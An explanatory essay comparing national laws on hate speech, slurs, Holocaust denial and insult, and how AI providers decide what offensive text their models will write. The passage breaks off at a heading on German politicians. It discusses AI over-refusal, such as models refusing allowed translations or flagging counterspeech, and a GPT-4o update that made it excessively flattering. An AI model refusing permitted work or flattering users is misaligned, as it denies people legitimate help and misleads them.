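# Offensive speech law in different countries and whether AI models should refuse differently in each

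## What a provider decides when a user asks for offensive words

Nearly every country restricts some offensive speech, but the restrictions differ. Some countries punish hate speech against racial or religious groups. Others also punish rudeness to an official or a neighbour, or mockery of a monarch or a religion. A sentence that is legal in one country can bring a fine or a prison term in another.

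Large language models, the programs that write text on request in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made this old difference between legal systems a practical problem for a handful of companies. A model's provider (the company that trains it and offers it, directly or through other firms' products) serves users in most of the world. When a user asks for offensive words, the model can write them, write something milder, or decline. In a refusal, the model says openly that it will not do what the user asked. An evasive answer leaves out the offensive part or changes the subject without saying so, which some studies call soft moderation. The provider determines in advance, intentionally or not, which response the user gets and whether a user in Bangkok gets the same one as a user in Boston.

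### Five requests

Five requests bring out most of the difficulty:

1. Translate a passage from a novel in which one character calls another by a racial slur.
2. Write a joke that uses the same slur, for posting online.
3. Write a vulgar "roast", a run of comic insults, of a named government minister.
4. Write a satirical verse about a reigning king.
5. Write a text arguing that the Holocaust did not happen.

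A slur is a word whose ordinary use insults people for belonging to a group, such as a race, a caste or a religion. The translation and the joke contain the same slur. The roast and the verse attack a person rather than a group, and need no slur. The denial text might not contain any rude words, since a user could ask for it in polite academic prose. So a provider that worked from a list of forbidden slurs would block the translation, which is probably the most innocent of the five requests, and allow the denial text.

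### Use, mention and reclaimed use

Philosophers of language distinguish using a word from mentioning it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example that a person who writes that bananas have a peel uses the word, while a person who writes that "bananas" has seven letters mentions it. Under the definition the paper adopts, a writer mentions words when the words refer to some property of themselves, such as their spelling, their meaning or who said them. A person uses a slur by applying it to someone, and mentions it by quoting, translating or discussing it. The translator of the novel mentions the slur, while the joke in the second request will normally use it.

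The distinction applies to whole claims as well as single words. One pair of sentences in the study by Gligorić and colleagues contains an assertion that Jews are born greedy and a reply that traces this charge to medieval stereotypes. The reply repeats the offensive phrase word for word because it could hardly rebut the charge without stating it. A teacher giving a school lesson on Holocaust denial must also set out the claims that the user making the fifth request wants the model to assert.

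People can usually tell from context whether a writer is using an offensive word or only mentioning it. Software has found this harder, partly because people writing online often leave out the quotation marks that would signal a mention. When Gligorić and colleagues tested the models of the day, GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies written to rebut hate speech. Across rebuttals of hate speech and misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged about 16% of those where it had missed the distinction, compared with under 5% of those where it had recognized it. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors. Those models and percentages are now out of date, but a system that reacts to offensive words regardless of the writer's purpose still silences people who quote abuse in order to object to it.

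Reclaimed use doesn't fit neatly into either category. Members of an insulted group sometimes use the slur among themselves, applying it to someone, often themselves, but without contempt. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) uses the philosopher Robin Jeshion's distinction between pride reclamation, which expresses dignity in belonging to the group, and insular reclamation, which expresses camaraderie within it. Whether a sentence is reclaimed use depends on who is speaking to whom, which is often unclear from the text.

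Members of the community a slur targets are best placed to judge its use, but they disagree about it too. Chance and colleagues asked 21 people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to judge social media posts containing a slur that their own community had reclaimed, with 100 posts for each of three slurs. The three groups scored 0.15, 0.06 and 0.21 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what random answers would produce. The sample is tiny and came through networks of AI researchers, so the exact figures should not carry much weight, but 0.06 is close to no agreement.

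Models therefore have no clear answer to learn from, and they do badly. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight models on the same 300 posts. None reliably matched the community's judgement, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. The models tested, including GPT-4o, were well behind current ones. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, found that two older toxicity classifiers rated examples with reclaimed slurs as the most toxic. The classifiers probably treated a word that means "excellent" in queer slang as the misogynistic insult it is elsewhere.

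### Where refusals come from

Between a user's request and the reply on the screen there are several points at which a refusal can arise.

The first stage is training, in which a provider trains a model on a very large body of text and then trains it further towards the kinds of answer the provider wants. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has written a long document of values for this purpose. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that the company uses the document directly in training, to produce synthetic examples and to rank candidate responses. A habit of refusing that a model picks up in training applies in every country unless something at a later stage changes it.

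System instructions are text that the provider, or a company building a product on the model, adds to the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. They can differ by product, by country, or between adults and children, and changing them doesn't require retraining the model.

The last layer is a guardrail classifier, a separate model that checks requests or answers against a written policy. Google's ShieldGemma, for example, takes in a text and a policy and returns a probability that the text breaks the policy, and the operator chooses the probability above which to block it. The wording of the policy matters a good deal. Chance and Chang point out that ShieldGemma's hate speech policy explicitly names racial slurs, whereas the policy behind Meta's Llama Guard 3 covers content that demeans or dehumanises people for their personal characteristics, which on a faithful reading excludes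 friendly uses of reclaimed slurs. A third filter, WildGuard, gives yes-or-no verdicts without identifying the category of harm.

Providers have no agreed definition of hate speech to put into such a policy. The term broadly means expression that attacks people for a protected characteristic, but *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (Korre, Muti and colleagues, 2024) collected 493 definitions from more than 100 cultures. Race, religion, nationality and ethnicity were the most common grounds in the legal texts. Disability and gender were among the most common in platforms' own policies but not in the laws. In the study's tests, giving three open models different definitions changed their classifications. A provider could in principle swap one country's definition for another's in the filter without changing the model. However, Chance and Chang found that defining reclaimed use changed the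 reasons models gave more than their decisions.

A provider may have a written rulebook that applies across these layers. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks its rules by who can change them. Nobody can override a "root" rule in conversation, not even OpenAI through a system message. OpenAI can adjust "system" rules, and developers or users can change the defaults below them. The ban on hateful content aimed at protected groups, including slurs, is a root rule, with an exception for critical, analytical or educational treatment. The rule against gratuitous abuse of individuals is only a default, so users can override it by explicitly asking. In OpenAI's example, a short, balding computer science professor asks for a roast, and the model should provide one.

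The five requests are fairly easy to sort under those rules. The joke is not allowed. The translation is, because OpenAI lets the model translate sensitive material that the user has supplied. The roast and the verse are also allowed, so long as the jokes leave out race, religion and similar traits. The denial text most naturally falls under the ban on content that demeans a protected group, although the model could still quote denialist claims to refute them. The outcome nearly always depends on whether the target is a protected group. Many national laws use a different test. In Thailand, where insulting the king is a crime, the verse is the dangerous request, even though these rules would allow it.

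OpenAI has since reorganised the rulebook, publishing the new version on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions and finds the ranking of authority fundamentally unchanged, with more emphasis at root level on violations of applicable law. Most rules remain defaults that users and developers can alter, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

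A model can also refuse by accident. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour the company's rules do not call for, and that a model may produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in new situations. For example, a model that saw a slur in training almost only in requests it was supposed to refuse could easily learn to refuse any request containing the word, including a translator's request that the rules allow. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts a comparable case from April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, contrary to OpenAI's published rules. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* also acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. So when a model refuses a request in one language and grants it in another, the company may not have chosen the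 difference.

Measured against the law in the user's country, a model over-refuses when it declines a request the law permits and under-refuses when it answers one the law forbids.

### How a chatbot differs from a social network

Much of the experience with offensive speech online comes from social networks, and only part of it applies to AI models. A network distributes what its users write, often to many readers, and mostly decides afterwards whether to remove it. It can also geoblock a post, hiding it only from users who appear to be in a given country.

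A chatbot composes the words. Until it answers, there is no roast of the minister to take down, and if it refuses, there won't be one unless the user writes it without help. The user supplied the idea and the model supplied the sentences, so it is unclear whom the law should treat as the author. The first and often only reader is the user who asked for the roast, and the minister never sees it unless that user passes it on. That is a reason to worry less about a chatbot's reply than about a public post. But the provider has very little information when it decides. OpenAI itself notes that a model rarely knows a user's full situation, intentions or later use of an answer. Most users who plan to post a joke don't announce it, as the user in the second request does.

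### Four places

Which national laws apply to a request can depend on where the user, the audience and the target are, and where the provider is based. A student in Toronto might ask a San Francisco company's chatbot for a satirical verse about the king of Thailand to share in a group chat with cousins in Bangkok. The user is in Canada, the audience and the target are in Thailand, and the provider is in the United States. If the student asks again from Bangkok, the user, the audience and the target are all in Thailand.

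A provider knows its own location and can usually estimate the user's country from the internet connection. The target is often clear from the request. The audience is the hardest to identify, because it may not exist yet and only the user knows who it will be. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI told its models to work within applicable law and gave the locations of the user and the developer as examples of what might determine which law applies. It did not mention where the audience or the target is, although that is arguably where an insult does its harm.

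### Three policies

A provider facing all this has three broad policies open to it.

Localisation means changing what the model will say according to the user's country. The model would refuse to write the verse about the king for a user in Thailand but would write it for a user in Canada. If the provider had no objection of its own to the denial text, the model would write it only in countries where the law allows it, which excludes Germany.

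A provider with a single global standard applies the same content rules in every country, whether those rules are strict or permissive. It might agree to write the verse and refuse to write the denial text for all users, for reasons that don't depend on any particular statute.

Under the strictest-law default, a provider refuses in every country whatever is unlawful in any country it serves. This also treats all users alike, but here legislatures set the rules, and the most restrictive law on each subject applies everywhere. The student in Toronto would not get the verse, because Thailand forbids it.

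Perfect localisation would avoid both over-refusal and under-refusal, at least under the user's own law. A single standard will usually produce some of each. The strictest-law default leads to very little under-refusal but a great deal of over-refusal.

Providers can combine a global standard with localisation. OpenAI's 2025 rules banned slurs aimed at protected groups in every country. Local law could require the model to omit more, and the model had to tell the user in each response what it had omitted and why. Local law could add restrictions but not lift the ban on slurs. The model could therefore omit the verse about the king for a user in Thailand, but it would still refuse the slur joke to a user in the United States, where the joke is generally lawful.

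## Slurs and hatred against groups in national law

The slur joke is lawful in the United States because American law has no general offence of hate speech. Most other democracies have one, but they define it differently. Some protect only racial groups, while others also protect groups defined by religion, disability or sexual orientation. Depending on the country, prosecutors may have to prove that the words were likely to cause violence, to stir up hatred, or merely to offend. This difference matters most because it largely determines how much offensive speech stays lawful. Countries also differ on whether the speaker must have intended the effect, whether private speech counts, which defences are available and how heavy the penalty is.

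### Imminent violence and threats

The modern American rule comes from Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, had invited a television crew to a rally where he made abusive remarks about Black and Jewish people and spoke of possible "revengeance" against the government, which he accused of suppressing white people. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction, holding that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and the words are likely to produce it. A state therefore cannot punish a speaker merely for stirring up hatred or calling for violence at some indefinite time.

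A later case shows why an American legislature could not simply ban slurs. In 1990 teenagers in St. Paul, Minnesota, burned a cross in a Black family's yard, and the city prosecuted one of them under an ordinance against symbols that arouse anger or alarm on the basis of race, colour, creed, religion or gender. Minnesota's highest court had read the ordinance as covering only "fighting words", face-to-face insults likely to provoke a fight, which governments may prohibit. The Supreme Court still struck it down in R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul (1992) because the city had banned fighting words on only a few subjects, which let opponents of racism use abuse that racists could not. A ban on racial slurs alone would have the same defect.

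Burning a cross can still be a crime when it is a threat. In Virginia v. Black (2003), the Court ruled that states may punish people who burn a cross to intimidate, but that a jury may not presume this intent from the burning alone. In Counterman v. Colorado (2023), it added that a person can be convicted of making a threat only if they at least consciously disregarded the risk that others would see it as one.

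Distress alone, however severe, doesn't justify liability in US law. Members of the Westboro Baptist Church picketed near the funeral of a Marine, Matthew Snyder, with signs attacking gay people, Catholics and the armed forces, and a jury awarded Snyder's father millions of dollars. A federal appeals court reversed the award, and the Supreme Court upheld that reversal in Snyder v. Phelps (2011) because the picketers had addressed public issues from public land. The Slants, an Asian American rock band, chose their name to reclaim a slur, and the trademark office refused to register the name, citing a statute against disparaging marks. In Matal v. Tam (2017), the Court held that statute unconstitutional, and its reasoning would also protect a band that meant the slur as an insult.

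Incitement, threats, fighting words and targeted harassment remain punishable, and a court can lengthen the sentence for an assault if the attacker chose the victim because of race. An employer may also have to pay damages for letting slurs become routine at work. These rules don't normally cover a joke or a Holocaust-denial essay that someone posts for the general public.

### Stirring up hatred

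In English law, Part III of the Public Order Act 1986 makes it an offence to use threatening, abusive or insulting words with the intention of stirring up racial hatred, or in circumstances where they are likely to stir it up. The law protects groups defined by colour, race, nationality, citizenship, or ethnic or national origins. If prosecutors can't prove an intention to stir up hatred, they must show that the speaker at least knew the words might be threatening, abusive or insulting. The maximum penalty is seven years in prison, and prosecutions require the Attorney General's consent.

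The 1986 Act also covers people who didn't write the words. A publisher or distributor can be liable, and so can someone who possesses inflammatory material with a view to publishing it. For a play, whoever presents or directs it can be liable, but the court must consider the performance as a whole, so a racist character's lines don't by themselves make the play criminal.

Parliament gave religious groups narrower protection than racial groups. An offence added in 2006 covers only threatening words intended to stir up religious hatred, and it expressly leaves people free to ridicule or insult a religion. Parliament later extended this offence to hatred based on sexual orientation. An insulting post that is likely to stir up hatred of Pakistanis can therefore be a crime in England when a similar post about Muslims is not. Jews and Sikhs have the wider protection because English courts treat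 them as ethnic groups. Scotland replaced the main racial hatred provisions with its own in April 2024.

Section 319(2) of Canada's Criminal Code makes it a crime to wilfully promote hatred against a group identified by characteristics such as race, religion, age, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity or disability. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. James Keegstra, a high school teacher in Alberta, taught pupils that Jews were treacherous and had invented the Holocaust, and expected them to repeat this in exams. He challenged the law, but the Supreme Court of Canada upheld it in 1990 by four votes to three. The majority relied on the law's narrow scope. A likelihood of hatred is not enough for a conviction, because the speaker must intend to promote hatred or know that this is practically certain to follow, and truth is a defence.

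In a 2013 civil case, the same court ruled on how severe speech must be before the law can ban it. William Whatcott had delivered flyers attacking gay people to homes in Saskatchewan. The province's human rights code banned publications that exposed a group to hatred, and also those that ridiculed it, belittled it or affronted its dignity. The court upheld the ban on exposing a group to hatred and struck down the other bans.

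The Parliament of Canada's *Combatting Hate Act* (2026) adds a similar limit to the Criminal Code. It defines hatred as an intense and extreme emotion associated with vilification and detestation, and provides that a statement doesn't promote hatred solely because it humiliates, hurts or offends. That helps whoever wrote the slur joke. But the Act also makes the law stricter by removing a defence for good-faith opinions on religious subjects or texts, and by creating a separate hate-crime offence for anyone who commits another federal crime out of hatred. One clause protects religious, educational, political and scientific statements on matters of public interest, as long as the speaker doesn't wilfully promote hatred by making them. This is nearly circular, since a speaker who doesn't wilfully promote hatred has committed no offence anyway. The Attorney General must still consent to a prosecution.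 The changes took effect on 18 July 2026, the date announced in the Department of Justice Canada's *Canada’s stronger hate crime protections become law* (2026).

Section 130 of Germany's Criminal Code covers inciting hatred or calling for violence against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, or any other section of the population. It also covers attacks on human dignity that insult or malign such a group. In each case the words must be capable of disturbing the public peace, but they need not actually disturb it. The dignity test excludes much ordinary abuse, because German courts look for words that deny the targets their standing as equal members of society. The penalty is three months to five years in prison.

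France has a lower threshold. Its press law of 1881 covers nearly all public expression, including social media posts. It punishes provoking discrimination, hatred or violence against people because of their origin, ethnicity, nation, race or religion, and gives similar protection on grounds of sex, sexual orientation, gender identity and disability. It also punishes public insult on the same grounds, which requires only an abusive or contemptuous expression, whether or not anyone is likely to hate the group as a result. The slur joke is therefore much more likely to be illegal in France than in Canada. Provocation and insult can each bring a year in prison and a fine of €45,000.

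### Gross offence

Britain also has an offence with a lower threshold than stirring up hatred. Section 127 of the Communications Act 2003 makes it a crime to send a "grossly offensive" message over a public electronic communications network. The offence doesn't require hatred or a particular kind of target, and the maximum sentence is six months in prison. The wording comes from a 1935 law on telephone calls.

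The leading case, *DPP v Collins* (2006), also arose from telephone calls. Over two years, a man in Leicestershire rang the offices of his Member of Parliament to rant about immigration, and used slurs for Black and Asian people both to staff and on the answering machine. Magistrates found the messages offensive, but not grossly offensive. The House of Lords disagreed. It held that courts must apply the standards of "an open and just multi-racial society" and ask whether the words are liable to cause gross offence to the people they relate to, regardless of how the person who answers the phone reacts. The sender must also have intended to insult those people, or have been aware that they might take the words that way. The caller met that test because he could only have chosen some of the words for their abusive character.

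Most mentions of a slur and some reclaimed uses should pass the same test. Lord Bingham, who gave the main judgment, observed that people may use otherwise insulting language affectionately or as a badge of honour. In the court below, Lord Justice Sedley had said that a scriptwriter who emails a director about a film's dialogue is unlikely to break the law, however offensive the lines. The House of Lords rejected Sedley's view that the offence exists to protect recipients, but agreed that context matters. A translator working on a novel is in much the same position as the scriptwriter.

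Rowbottom (2024), in *Private conversations and standards of propriety*, argues that the section 127 offence relies on open-ended standards of propriety that do little to guide behaviour, and that prosecutors can use it against speech far below the threshold for inciting racial hatred. In 2021 the Law Commission, the official law reform body, recommended replacing the offence with one based on likely and intended harm. The government put the replacement into an early version of the Online Safety Bill but removed it after some MPs complained that it would restrict free speech, which left the broader section 127 offence in force.

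Australia's best-known rule has a low threshold too, but it is civil. Section 18C of the Racial Discrimination Act 1975 makes it unlawful to do something in public that is reasonably likely to offend, insult, humiliate or intimidate a person or group, if the act is done because of their race, colour or national or ethnic origin. The target complains to the Australian Human Rights Commission and can then sue, usually for an apology, a removal order or damages. Section 18D exempts artistic work, academic debate and fair comment if the speaker acts reasonably and in good faith.

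In January 2026 the Australian government proposed a draft law that would have made it a crime to promote or incite racial, national or ethnic hatred, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 34, 2025-26* (2026). Neither the opposition Coalition nor the Greens supported the offence, according to the Australian Jewish News' *ECAJ on watered-down laws*, and the government dropped it. The final law has no racial vilification offence, as the Attorney-General's Department notes in *Combatting Antisemitism, Hate and Extremism (Criminal and Migration Laws) Act 2026*. It increases penalties for advocating violence against protected groups, requires courts to treat racial hatred as an aggravating factor in sentencing, and lets the government list hate groups. State laws go further in New South Wales and Victoria, which both introduced new offences of inciting hatred in 2025.

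British law also changed in 2026, mainly on sentencing. In England and Wales, assault, criminal damage, harassment and some public order offences carry heavier penalties if the offender shows racial or religious hostility towards the victim, for example by shouting a slur during the offence. Section 145 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) extends these aggravated offences to hostility related to disability, sexual orientation, transgender identity and, in most cases, sex. The section did not take effect at royal assent and needed a later starting date. The Act also repeals the code of practice on police records of "non-crime hate incidents", according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026).

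More reform may follow. In the *Independent Review of Public Order and Hate Crime Legislation* (2025), the government acknowledged that people see these laws as inconsistently applied and commissioned an outside review of them. Lord Macdonald, a former chief prosecutor, submitted the review in May 2026. The campaign group Free Speech Union reported in *Major policing reforms delayed until Autumn as Labour changes its leader* (2026) that the government had put off publishing it until the autumn.

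### Public and private speech

A user who asks for a joke may want to share it with a large following or with one friend, and many laws treat these cases differently. The English offence of stirring up racial hatred doesn't cover words spoken inside a home if only people in that home or another can hear them. Canada exempts private conversation from its offence of promoting hatred, and Australia's section 18C doesn't apply to private acts.

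Section 127 has no such exception. In the House of Lords, Lord Brown concluded that two racists who used slurs to each other on the telephone would both commit the offence, even if neither was offended. The same conversation in the street would be lawful. Lord Brown admitted that this result had not been obvious to him at first, but he accepted it because the offence protects the public network from misuse and doesn't depend on the listener's feelings.

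In 2024 the High Court applied this reasoning to a closed WhatsApp group. Two police officers had joked there about shooting people, about using tasers on children and people with Down's syndrome, and about domestic violence victims who "don't listen". Nobody in the group took offence. A magistrates' court sentenced both men to 12 weeks in custody, and the High Court upheld the convictions. The fact that they were police officers weighed heavily, but Rowbottom warns that the reasoning could extend to teachers, doctors or others in positions of responsibility. Rowbottom also notes that only a very small percentage of messages that technically break section 127 reach the authorities. Someone who sends the slur joke to a friend in Manchester could therefore be breaking the law but is very unlikely to be prosecuted.

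France's Penal Code treats non-public racist insults as a separate, lesser offence, punishable by a fine of up to €1,500. Only public racist insults can lead to a prison term.

Germany filled a different gap in 2021. Until then, someone who mailed an antisemitic tirade to a Jewish organisation might escape section 130, because a private letter was unlikely to disturb the public peace, and also the ordinary insult offence if the letter attacked Jews in general. Section 192a of the Criminal Code now makes it a crime to send someone content that degrades a group they belong to, including groups defined by nationality, race, religion, ethnic origin, ideology, disability or sexual orientation. The maximum penalty is two years in prison. The offence covers only unsolicited content, so a colleague who sends a Jewish historian copies of antisemitic letters at the historian's request doesn't commit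 it.

### Holocaust denial and banned symbols

Laws against Holocaust denial target a claim, so polite wording offers little protection. Under section 130(3) of the German criminal code, a person who publicly denies, approves or plays down the Nazi genocide in a way that could disturb the public peace faces up to five years in prison. An exemption for art, research, teaching and reporting on history allows a teacher to set out denialist claims to rebut them, but it doesn't protect a denialist who merely writes like a scholar. France has punished denial since 1990, when it amended its press law to cover denial of the crimes against humanity defined for the Nuremberg trials. The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a €45,000 fine.

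In 2022, Canada made it an offence to wilfully promote antisemitism by condoning, denying or downplaying the Holocaust, except in private conversation. Besides the statement itself, prosecutors must prove that the accused meant to promote antisemitism or was almost certain that the statement would do so.

England and Wales have no specific offence of Holocaust denial, as Law & Religion UK explains in *Is Holocaust denial a crime in England and Wales?* (2019), but prosecutors can use section 127 against some of it. In 2018 a London court convicted Alison Chabloz, a self-described Holocaust denier, over three antisemitic songs available on YouTube. The Crown Court later upheld the convictions. Its rulings don't bind other courts, although the Campaign Against Antisemitism claimed a landmark precedent, as Euronews reported in *London court upholds Holocaust denial conviction against singer*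 (2019).

The High Court's later decision in the same case is binding, but it addressed different questions. According to Law & Religion UK's *Holocaust denial, hyperlinks and YouTube* (2019), the judges held that Chabloz had caused an offensive message to be sent by pasting a link to a performance of two of the songs into a blog. They also held that uploading a video to YouTube's server counts as sending it, even if no person receives it. They did not rule that denial is always grossly offensive.

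A Scottish court came closer to that in 2024. France wanted to try Vincent Raynouard for videos denying the Holocaust, and Scotland could extradite him only if his conduct would also be a crime in Scotland. The court found that it would be, under section 127. In a passage that Rowbottom quotes, the court added that such statements would grossly offend any reasonable person, including people outside the communities concerned. Someone who denied the Holocaust in a sober essay might be less likely to be convicted than someone who did so in a mocking song, but would still risk conviction.

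Courts elsewhere have also applied general laws on racism to Holocaust denial. In 2002 an Australian court used section 18C to order Fredrick Töben to remove denialist material from a website. Although section 18C is a civil rule, another judge sentenced Töben to three months in prison in 2009 for defying court orders. In 2003 Brazil's Supreme Court upheld the racism conviction of Siegfried Ellwanger, a publisher of antisemitic and denialist books.

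Symbols can be unlawful even when no argument accompanies them. Section 86a of the German criminal code bans the public use of emblems, slogans and greetings of unconstitutional organisations, including the Nazi party, and carries a penalty of up to three years in prison. The ban can cover a short phrase made of ordinary words. In 2024 a court in Halle fined the politician Björn Höcke €13,000 for saying "Everything for Germany", a slogan of the Nazi storm troopers, at a rally. But in 2007 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a trader selling crossed-out swastikas had committed no offence, because the designs plainly expressed opposition to Nazism.

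The new Canadian symbol offence is narrower. It applies only when someone wilfully promotes hatred by publicly displaying the Nazi *Hakenkreuz*, the SS bolts, the noose or a symbol of a listed terrorist group. The statute uses the German word for the Nazi emblem, which distinguishes it from the swastika that Hindus, Buddhists and Jains use in worship. It also allows displays for legitimate purposes such as journalism, education and art.

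### Slurs aimed at a person

Some countries punish people for directing a slur at a member of the group it insults. The harm these laws address is humiliation, so prosecutors don't have to show that the slur could lead anyone else to hate the group.

India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act of 1989 protects Dalits, whom Hindu society once treated as untouchable, and indigenous peoples. Since an amendment took effect in 2016, one clause has specifically made it a crime to abuse a member of these groups by caste name in a place within public view, with a penalty of six months to five years in prison. Only someone outside the protected groups can commit the offence, so the Act doesn't cover a Dalit who uses a caste slur against another Dalit. Official lists and certificates also use caste names, but the Supreme Court of India held in Swaran Singh v. State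 (2008) that using one can be an offence if people today use it as a term of abuse.

The Indian offence covers only insults made "within public view". In 2020 the Supreme Court quashed a charge over insults inside a house where no member of the public was present. The Kerala High Court has since held that a video posted online is within public view. A caste joke posted online could therefore meet this requirement, but the prosecution would still need an identifiable victim, and a joke about a caste in general might not have one. India also has a general offence of promoting enmity between groups, which carries up to three years in prison.

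Brazil punishes racial insults more severely than many countries punish incitement. A 2023 law moved the offence of insulting someone's dignity because of race, colour, ethnicity or national origin from the Penal Code into the country's racism statute, and raised the penalty to two to five years in prison. An insult to one person can therefore bring a sentence more than twice the Canadian maximum for promoting hatred against a group. The same law increases the penalty by a third to a half if the offence takes place in a context of relaxation, fun or recreation, so joking can lead to a longer sentence. In 2025 the Superior Court of Justice held that insulting a white person solely for being white is not racial insult.

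When the target is a whole group, Brazilian prosecutors use a separate offence of practising or inciting discrimination or prejudice. It carries two to five years in prison if the words appear on social media. The slur joke, posted online and aimed at no one in particular, would more naturally fall under this offence.

South Africa can prosecute the use of slurs under the old common-law crime of *crimen injuria*, the unlawful, intentional and serious violation of another person's dignity or privacy. The definition doesn't mention race or particular words. In 2016 Vicki Momberg, a white estate agent who had just been robbed, used South Africa's most notorious anti-Black slur 48 times to police officers and emergency operators. In 2018 a magistrate's court sentenced her to three years in prison, with one year suspended. The crime requires a victim whose dignity suffers, so it applies much more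 readily to a tirade like Momberg's than to a joke addressed to nobody in particular.

A list of slurs would miss some racial insults. In a 2018 dismissal case, South Africa's Constitutional Court held that a worker who angrily called a colleague "swart man", Afrikaans for "black man", had used racist and derogatory language. Both words are ordinary descriptions in other settings, but the court considered the confrontation in which the worker said them and the country's history of apartheid. South Africa's president signed a broader hate speech statute in May 2024, but it needed a further proclamation to take effect.

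### Official duties and restraining orders

Japan's 2016 national hate speech act declares that unfair discriminatory speech against people of foreign origin who live lawfully in Japan is unacceptable. It gives national and local government duties to provide counselling and education, but it doesn't prohibit such speech or set penalties. In the city of Kawasaki, an ordinance allows fines of up to ¥500,000 for people who repeat hate speech in public places after a warning and an order to stop. Targets can also sue over abuse directed at them specifically. In 2014 the Supreme Court let stand an award of about ¥12 million to a Korean school in Kyoto after an anti-Korean group picketed its gates with loudspeakers.

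Singapore gives its government much more power to intervene. Parliament passed the Maintenance of Racial Harmony Act in February 2025. The Act brings together race offences from the Penal Code, under which wounding racial feelings or promoting racial enmity carried up to three years in prison. It also lets the home affairs minister issue a restraining order, without a prior trial, against someone involved in making or spreading content that threatens racial harmony, and breaking the order is a crime.

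Complaining about racism can be an offence under such laws. In 2023 a Singapore court sentenced the rapper Subhas Nair to six weeks in jail for attempting to promote ill will between racial and religious groups. Nair had alleged in online posts and on stage that the authorities and media treated Chinese offenders more leniently than offenders from minorities. American law would protect that speech, and English prosecutors would struggle to show that it met the definition of the racial hatred offence.

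### Three requests in six countries

The table below applies these laws to the translation, the joke and the Holocaust-denial text. We assume that a human writes each one and makes it public in the country named. We also assume that the translation is faithful, and that the joke ridicules a racial group without naming or threatening anyone. The denial text is in polite academic prose and presents its claims as true. "Uncertain" marks cells where the outcome depends on the exact wording or on a point the courts have not settled.

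| Country | Translation of a novel containing a slur | Joke using the slur | Text denying the Holocaust |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| United Kingdom (England and Wales) | Lawful, since context counts | **Uncertain.** A court could find it grossly offensive; stirring up hatred is harder to prove | **Uncertain.** No specific offence, but section 127 may apply |
| Germany | Lawful | **Uncertain.** Depends on whether it attacks human dignity and could disturb the public peace | Crime |
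| Canada | Lawful | **Uncertain.** Probably no crime unless it wilfully promotes hatred | **Uncertain.** Crime if the author wilfully promotes antisemitism by it |
| Brazil | Lawful | **Uncertain.** Probably a crime if it incites prejudice, with a higher penalty for humour | **Uncertain.** No specific offence, but the racism law may apply, as it did to Ellwanger |
| Japan | Lawful | Lawful under the 2016 act | Lawful |

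## Insults to individuals, rulers and religions in national law

Many countries have laws that protect the honour of individuals, and often give extra protection to rulers, national symbols or religions. These laws apply to a roast of a minister or a verse about a king, which hate speech laws rarely cover because neither has to mention race or religion.

### Insult and defamation

Defamation depends on a claim of fact, such as that a minister took a bribe, and the person who made the claim can usually escape liability by proving it true. An insult offence punishes abuse itself because it attacks the target's honour. Calling the minister a bloated toad can therefore be an offence even though it makes no claim that anyone could check.

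The German Criminal Code, in the English translation on the legal database juris, treats insults and degrading factual claims separately. Section 185 punishes insult with up to a year in prison or a fine, and up to two years if the insult is public. Section 186 covers degrading factual claims that the speaker can't prove, and section 187 covers those the speaker knows to be untrue. Under section 192, even a true statement can be an insult because of its form or the circumstances, for example if a wedding guest shouts about the groom's old fraud conviction during the speeches.

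Some insults also imply factual claims. Calling someone a "liar", for example, implies that they said something untrue. The German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2021), notes that a statement worded as a value judgement can contain factual claims, and that courts have developed a large body of case law on distinguishing the two.

Switzerland has similar honour offences but a milder penalty for insult. Under Article 177 of its Criminal Code, an insult by word, writing, image or gesture brings at most a monetary penalty of 90 daily units, whose value depends on the offender's means. Spreading a defamatory claim one knows to be false can bring up to three years in prison. In both countries, prosecution for ordinary insult normally requires a complaint from the target, and the court can excuse people who trade insults on the spot.

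Japan's insult offence covers public abuse that alleges no fact. Until 2022 the maximum penalty was less than 30 days' detention or a fine of less than ¥10,000. In May 2020 Hana Kimura, a professional wrestler who appeared on the reality show *Terrace House*, died by suicide after extensive online abuse. Two men who had taken part were fined ¥9,000 each. Parliament then raised the maximum to a year in prison or a fine of ¥300,000, effective July 2022. The Japan Federation of Bar Associations had opposed the change, fearing that it would deter legitimate criticism. Parliament required a review of the change's effect on free expression after three years.

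American law mostly permits such abuse. In 1983 *Hustler* magazine printed a parody of a liquor advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell appeared to describe a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. A jury found no libel, because nobody could reasonably take the parody as fact, but awarded Falwell $200,000 for emotional distress. In Hustler Magazine v. Falwell (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the award. It held that a public figure can't recover damages for such a publication without proving that it contains a false statement of fact made knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. The Court rejected Falwell's argument that the parody was outrageous enough to be an exception, because jurors could judge outrageousness by their own tastes or their dislike of the speaker. A roast that makes no believable factual claim is therefore lawful in the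 United States, however vulgar it is.

### Politicians in Germany

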